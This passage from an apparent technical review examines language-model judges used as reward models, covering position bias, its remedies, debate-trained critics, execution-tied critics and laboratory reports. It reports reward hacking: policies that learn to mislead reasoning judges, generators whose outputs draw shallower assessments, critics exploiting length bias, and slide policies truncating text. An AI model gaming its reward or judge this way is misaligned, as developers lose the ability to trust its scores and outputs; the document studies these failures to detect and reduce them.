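Norman and colleagues measured how far the first position's win rate was from 50% for each of 21 judges. The difference ranged from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen3 8B. Reasoning models and the newest models generally had smaller biases, with exceptions such as GPT-5.4 (8.3 points) and DeepSeek V3.2 (9.4). Qwen3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash (12.5 points) gave almost the same verdicts when the team repeated the test, so a judge's verdicts can be highly repeatable and still depend on the order of the responses.

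Soumik, by contrast, calls position bias negligible in five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. That test used two identical answers and allowed ties, so a judge could easily avoid choosing by position. The bias tends to appear when outputs differ slightly and the judge has to pick one.

A judge can have no net order bias and still be inconsistent, because the bias cancels out if it favours the first output in half of the pairs where order changes its verdict and the second in the other half. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no net bias in Norman and colleagues' test, yet it gave conflicting verdicts on a quarter of the similar answers in SAGE. In a separate check of 1,120 pairs, Feng, Wang and colleagues found inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B.

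The size of the bias also depends on the task. On MT-Bench, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a net bias of only 4.1 points. On summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 pairs where Haiku's verdict didn't stay with the same output when the order changed. Haiku chose the second position both times in 794 of these pairs and the first position both times in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such pairs, and it chose the second position both times in 68 and the first in 38. A developer therefore needs to measure order effects on the kind of output the judge will score.

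In SAGE, longer reasoning made verdicts only slightly more consistent, and debate between copies of a model made them much less consistent. Most remedies therefore change how developers collect or combine verdicts.

#### What the remedies cost

Randomising the order of the responses takes no extra calls and prevents position bias from favouring one model across a whole benchmark. The order can still make any single verdict wrong, which adds noise when the verdict is used as a reward.

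Judging each pair in both orders takes twice as many calls. Averaging the two results cancels a constant position bias without discarding any pairs. Averaging works best with probabilities rather than printed verdicts, as in Wang, Zhang and Choi's test.

Discarding inconsistent verdicts also takes two calls per pair and leaves fewer pairs. Each usable verdict requires about 2.7 calls at Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's rate of inconsistency, and 8.4 at Llama 3 8B's. The remaining pairs are easier on average, so the judge looks more accurate than it would on the full set. Discarding verdicts is acceptable for cleaning a dataset, or for dropping individual criteria as CriterAlign does, but GRPO needs a reward for every output.

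Soumik tested a version that turns conflicting verdicts into ties. On 400 MT-Bench pairs, it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people by 4.7 points. Adding step-by-step reasoning and a rubric to the two calls raised the gain to 7.5 points and agreement to 71.0%, at about $0.001 per pair. Claude Sonnet 4 gained 11.5 points from the same combination and reached 69.5%, at about $0.015 per pair. It gained 7.3 points from reasoning alone with a single call. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o showed no significant gain. Some human labels in this test are ties, so the rule can also raise agreement by predicting more ties, without making the judge better at finding the preferred answer.

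A statistical model can correct for order without judging every pair twice. *DIAL* (2026) treats the order as an extra term in the Bradley-Terry model. In its simplest form,

P(A preferred) = σ(r_A − r_B + γ · o)

where o is +1 if A comes first and −1 if it comes second. With γ = 0.4, the first of two equally good outputs wins 60% of the time. The data must contain both orders, but not for every pair. The formula also predicts that order matters most when the outputs are close in quality, which is the pattern that *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes. DIAL then adjusts the corrected verdicts to a limited number of human comparisons, so its cost includes collecting those votes.

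Developers can also address order effects during training. J1, for example, rewards the judge for giving the same verdict in both orders as well as for being correct. This takes extra computation during training but not when the judge is in use.

Pointwise scoring removes the order of the outputs, but the order of the possible scores can still matter. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) rearranged the five levels of a rubric and found that judges favoured certain positions in the list, though not all favoured the same ones. Balancing the order over ten judgments per item removed this bias. Compared with ten judgments in a fixed order, balancing improved agreement with people in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, and never clearly reduced it. The gains came from the judges that had the strongest bias to begin with.

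## Training a model against a reasoning judge

A benchmark tests a judge on outputs collected beforehand. In training, the judge scores whatever the policy currently produces, and each update makes the outputs that the judge overrates more common. A judge can therefore do well on a benchmark and still work poorly as a reward model if training leads the policy to exploit a weakness that the benchmark rarely tests.

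Suppose one output in 1,000 has some feature that the judge greatly overrates. At most 0.2% of the benchmark's pairs will contain such an output, so overrating it can lower the judge's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Suppose also that each training step multiplies the odds of the feature by 1.05. The feature will then appear in about 12% of outputs after 100 steps and about 95% after 200.

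Length and formatting are obvious candidates for such a feature, since a policy can easily add both. Benchmarks also tend to pair outputs from different generators, whereas GRPO compares outputs from a single generator, which are harder for judges to tell apart. Accuracy can also understate how useful a judge is for training. RationalRewards was no more accurate than its teacher on text-to-image pairs but trained better image generators.

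### A large model as the reference judge

Liu and colleagues tested whether a judge that reasons is harder to exploit than one that doesn't. They needed a second judgment on thousands of outputs at many points in training, which would have been expensive to get from people. They instead used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference judge, following a design that Gao, Schulman and Hilton used in 2023. The reference judge labelled the training data for smaller judges and later graded the policies trained with those judges.

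The reference judge scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. The team then fine-tuned Qwen3 models on its labels. The direct judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to give only the score. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, first learned to reproduce the reference judge's chain of thought and score, and then trained with GRPO on the reward

reward = 1 − (judge's score − reference score)² / 81

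A judge receives a reward of 0.99 if its score is one point off the reference, 0.89 if it is three points off, and −1 if its output is malformed.

The team then trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. At various points, both the judge used in training and the reference judge scored each policy's answers to 1,000 new instructions.

Most policies trained with direct judges eventually received the top score of 9 from their own judge, but their scores from the reference judge rose at first and then fell to a low level. Larger direct judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it. With that judge, the team also tried four strengths of a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and none prevented the fall.

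The policies trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters scored highly with both their own judge and the reference judge. The reference judge's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. But when Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the policies had learned to mislead the judges instead of answering better.

The reference judge's high scores are therefore no evidence of quality. One of these policies, based on Llama 3.1, also did well with a judge that wasn't used in its training. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a baseline model's, the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.6% on creative writing, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. It scored only 39.1% on hard prompts, and the policies based on Qwen models did less well on the benchmark. A second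 Llama policy, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to the 92.4% and 86.8% that OpenAI's o3 scored. These figures include the benchmark's correction for style, so that correction isn't enough to catch the problem. Rewriting the reference judge's instructions to warn it about such outputs didn't solve the problem either.

### Why agreement was a poor guide

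The next table shows how well each judge agreed with the reference judge on 738 test examples, and what happened to the policies each judge was used to train. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, multiplied by 100.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies' final scores from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, 14 billion parameters | 87.8 | Low |
| Direct, 14 billion, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
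| Reasoning, 4 billion, no distillation | 85.1 | Low |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, no distillation | 86.0 | Low |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, about 43 tokens | 79.9 | Low |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, about 200 tokens | 86.0 | Mixed |
| Reasoning, 4 billion, high effort | 85.9 | High |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, about 982 tokens | 89.3 | High |

The direct judge with rubrics agreed with the reference judge more than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (89.7 against 85.9), but only the policies trained against the reasoning judge ended with high scores. The rubrics came from the reference judge, so giving the direct judge those criteria wasn't enough to produce high-scoring policies.

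Distillation had a large effect on the trained policies but barely changed the judges' agreement. Judges trained without it learned to reason through GRPO alone and never saw the reference judge's chains of thought. At 4 billion parameters, their agreement was less than one point lower, but the policies trained against them followed the same pattern as those trained with direct judges.

Longer reasoning improved both agreement and the policies' scores. The judge with the shortest reasoning also had less training data, about 125,000 examples instead of 165,000, which may partly explain why it did worse.

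Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge benefits from detailed supervision of its reasoning as well as its scores. A less flattering explanation is that a judge that learns to reason like the reference judge may also pick up its weaknesses, so a policy that exploits a shared weakness will score highly with both. Policies trained against judges without this supervision would also be exploiting weaknesses, but ones the reference judge doesn't share. The Arena-Hard results fit this explanation, since the Llama policies' methods also worked on GPT-4.1.

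Reasoning may still help before exploitation dominates. With judges of only 1.7 billion parameters, policies eventually declined under both kinds of judge, but those trained with the reasoning judge reached a higher peak first and declined less. It is unknown whether people would have preferred the answers at that peak.

The experiment used no human votes. Both the reference judge and the Arena-Hard judge were models. The training instructions covered general text tasks, with no web pages to run or images to inspect. The results give a strong reason not to rely on a judge's benchmark accuracy to predict its value in training, but they don't measure how well a reasoning judge for code or images would perform in training.

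For images, the closest evidence is about commonly used reward models, whether or not they reason. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines rewards for aesthetics, human preference and fidelity to the prompt. All of them failed to penalize structural flaws in the images, and generators trained with them kept producing these flaws. Combining rewards can't correct a flaw that none of them penalizes. Adding a reward designed to detect structural flaws made the flaws less common.

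### Giving the judge an opponent

A judge may miss a fault that another model could point out. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a critic to point out such faults while the policy was learning. They used competition-style mathematics problems with known answers. They kept the answers out of training and used them only to check the results, which is a more trustworthy measure than a reference judge.

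In each round, a generator writes a solution and a critic argues that it is wrong. A judge then reads both and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times, and the generator's reward is the share of votes in its favour:

generator's reward = r, critic's reward = 1 − r

If six of the eight votes are to accept the solution, the generator gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. One model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both roles and learns from both. The judge is a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stay fixed.

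In the comparison run, the judge read the solution without a critique. The generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although the judge itself hadn't changed. A generator can evidently learn to write outputs that a judge examines less closely, so a judge that writes thorough assessments at the start of training may not do so later.

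With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and the generator's accuracy remained near its peak of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. A model trained directly on the known answers reached 77.3%, so the critic recovered about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more useful than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

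Some of that stability may come from slower learning. The debate runs used a quarter of the usual learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the generator's solutions. But a further test suggests that the exchange itself matters. This test weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts then stayed most accurate when the generator could reply to the critique, less accurate with the critique alone, and least accurate with neither. With the reply, they were nearly as accurate as the stronger judge's verdicts in the ordinary debate.

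The critic can exploit the judge too. In early experiments without a length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every round, because the judge was biased towards long text. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. The critic also learned to object to nearly everything. Under one version of its instructions, it was supposed to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did.

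Simpler changes didn't help. Showing the judge two solutions side by side led to faster exploitation than showing it one, because the judge chose partly on grounds other than correctness. Adding a critic that didn't learn alongside the generator brought no improvement. Kenton and colleagues report that when Wells and colleagues tried debate in a similar set-up in 2026, accuracy rose but exploitation of the judge got worse, so the benefit seems to depend on the details of the set-up.

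The method suits faults that a critic can demonstrate. On a web page, the critic might point to a filter that does nothing, and the judge could run the page to check. When two working pages differ only in style, the critic has no error to point out, so its reward would depend on persuading the judge. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble telling sound arguments from merely plausible ones in such cases.

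### Tying a critic to test results

Code offers another safeguard, since tests can show when a critic is wrong. In *ExecuCritic*, Cao and He (2026) train a coder and a critic together, as two small sets of weights added to one frozen language model. For each task, the coder writes eight programs and the software runs the tests. The critic writes a short diagnosis of each program, then predicts whether it passes. Its score is the probability it assigns to a pass.

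The reward combines both sources:

advantage_i = A_i + 0.5 · ρ · S_i

A_i is the ordinary GRPO advantage computed from the test results, and S_i is the critic's score, standardized within the group in the same way. The factor ρ is the rank correlation between the critic's scores and the test results for that group. It is close to 1 when the critic ranks the passing programs above the failing ones and close to 0 when its scores are unrelated to the test results.

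Suppose a group has only four programs.

| Program | Test result | Critic's score | A | S | Combined advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | 0.9 | +1 | +1.4 | +1.63 |
| 2 | Pass | 0.6 | +1 | +0.2 | +1.09 |
| 3 | Fail | 0.5 | −1 | −0.2 | −1.09 |
| 4 | Fail | 0.2 | −1 | −1.4 | −1.63 |

Here ρ is 0.89. Programs 1 and 2 would get the same reward from the tests alone, but program 1 gets more with the critic. If the critic's scores had been unrelated to the test results, ρ would have been near 0 and the advantages would have stayed at about +1 and −1.

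The check shows that the critic can separate passing programs from failing ones, but not that it ranks programs 1 and 2 correctly. A critic that gave higher scores to longer programs among those that pass would still have a high ρ. Correlation is also undefined when all the programs in a group pass or all fail, so the formula as it stands gives no extra guidance for those groups.

The critic keeps learning from the coder's latest programs, unlike the fixed judges in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Its training rewards correct predictions, a clear gap between the scores of passing and failing programs, and a diagnosis that matches the type of failure, such as a timeout. During training, the correlation between its scores and the test results rose from 0.18 to 0.71.

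The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, in percent. The first column of figures is the average share of problems solved on six programming benchmarks. SWE-bench Lite contains 300 real issues from software projects.

| Version | Six benchmarks | SWE-bench Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Test rewards only, no critic | 44.9 | 14.6 |
| Critic, but not in the reward | 45.2 | 15.0 |
| Critic's score always trusted (ρ set to 1) | 46.0 | 15.8 |
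| Scalar reward model instead of written diagnoses | 46.5 | 16.0 |
| Full method | 48.3 | 18.3 |

The full method's solve rate is 3.4 points higher on the six benchmarks and 3.7 points higher on SWE-bench Lite (95% interval 1.9 to 5.5). Using the critic's scores without checking them against the tests loses about two-thirds of the improvement.

Replacing the written diagnoses with a scalar score lowers results by 1.8 and 2.3 points. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the diagnoses on training, because they also help after training. When none of the programs it runs passes, the coder reads the critique and tries again, for up to three rounds. With a single round, the full method scores 46.9% and 16.8%.

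Cao and He saw no reward hacking, but they measured success with tests, which the reward is also based on. A coding model trained this way could still write code that passes the tests but that developers would reject, as the maintainers in METR's study often did.

### What laboratories report

Two technical reports from 2026 describe model-based grading in large training runs. *MiMo-V2.6*, from Xiaomi, covers two models trained on software tasks, web design, games and other work. For code, Xiaomi uses a model to separate good solutions from poor ones among those that pass the tests.

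On most of its code tasks, the grader reads every attempt in a group together with the test outputs, and can run further tests. It ranks the passing solutions on matters such as precision, side effects and fit with the project's conventions. Each passing solution gets a quality factor f between 0 and 1, and its advantage becomes

new advantage = λ · f · old advantage

where λ is chosen so that the total for the passing solutions stays the same. If two of four solutions pass, each starts with an advantage of +0.5. With quality factors of 1 and 0.5, λ is 1.33 and the new advantages are about +0.67 and +0.33. The failing solutions stay at −0.5 at this step, so the grader can't reward polished code that doesn't work.

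On a subset of easier tasks, Xiaomi instead multiplies the test result by two rubric scores, one for the solution and one for how the model worked. A failed test still gives zero, but the rubric scores can rank solutions even when all of them pass, which ExecuCritic's correlation can't do.

Xiaomi compared training the smaller model on code with and without the group grader. Without it, the model's attempts became much longer and its test results stopped improving. With it, results kept improving through step 52 and the attempts grew longer slowly. Audits also found smaller patches that were easier to maintain, though Xiaomi doesn't specify in its report whether people or models did the audits. Grading took 12.7% of the compute for training the larger model.

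For websites, games, slides and similar work, no test can settle which design is best. Xiaomi first scores each output against a rubric covering function, instruction following, layout and basic appearance. A grader then compares the rendered outputs in each group and rewards the clearly better ones. Scores on Xiaomi's own visual coding benchmark rose during training, but where Xiaomi's report describes this reward and these results, it includes no comparison with human votes.

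Other systems for front-end code also score the rendered page. In *WebGen-R1* (2026), a vision-language model rates screenshots of a website from 0 to 5, but only if the site renders. *ReLook* (2025) uses a critic that scores screenshots and suggests changes. The task in *UI2Code^N* (2025) is to reproduce a given design, so the judge scores the page's similarity to a target image from 0 to 100, which leaves less room for subjective judgment. *WebCoder* measures how much its reward judge's scores vary when the judge grades the same page again, which tests reliability but not agreement with people.

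The second laboratory report, *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes combining fixed rules, scalar reward models and generative reward models for general tasks such as writing and translation. According to the report, generative models are harder to exploit than scalar ones but give noisier scores, though it provides no measurements to support this. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the direct judges also generated their scores as text, and every policy trained with them learned to exploit them, so a generative format is evidently not enough to prevent exploitation.

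For slides, Z.ai used rules and measurements instead of written critiques. The reward checked the page's code, the size and position of the rendered elements, and visual signs such as unusual amounts of empty space. The policy still exploited loopholes, for instance by cutting off text that didn't fit, and Z.ai changed the rendering software to close them.

Z.ai asked people to compare GLM-5's slides with those of an earlier model, GLM-4.5. GLM-5 had a win rate of 67.5% overall and 65% for visual appeal. This is evidence of better slides, but the two models differ in much more than this reward, so the votes don't show how much the reward contributed.

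The report's closest check of a model judge against people was part of evaluation rather than training. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 opened finished web projects, tried them out and marked each requirement as met or not. It agreed with human experts on 94% of 130 requirements, and its ranking of eight models had a correlation of 0.86 with theirs. Most of the disagreements were about visual quality, where judgments depend more on taste. Z.ai measured this agreement on ordinary projects. It didn't train a policy to satisfy the judge and then compare the judge with the experts again.
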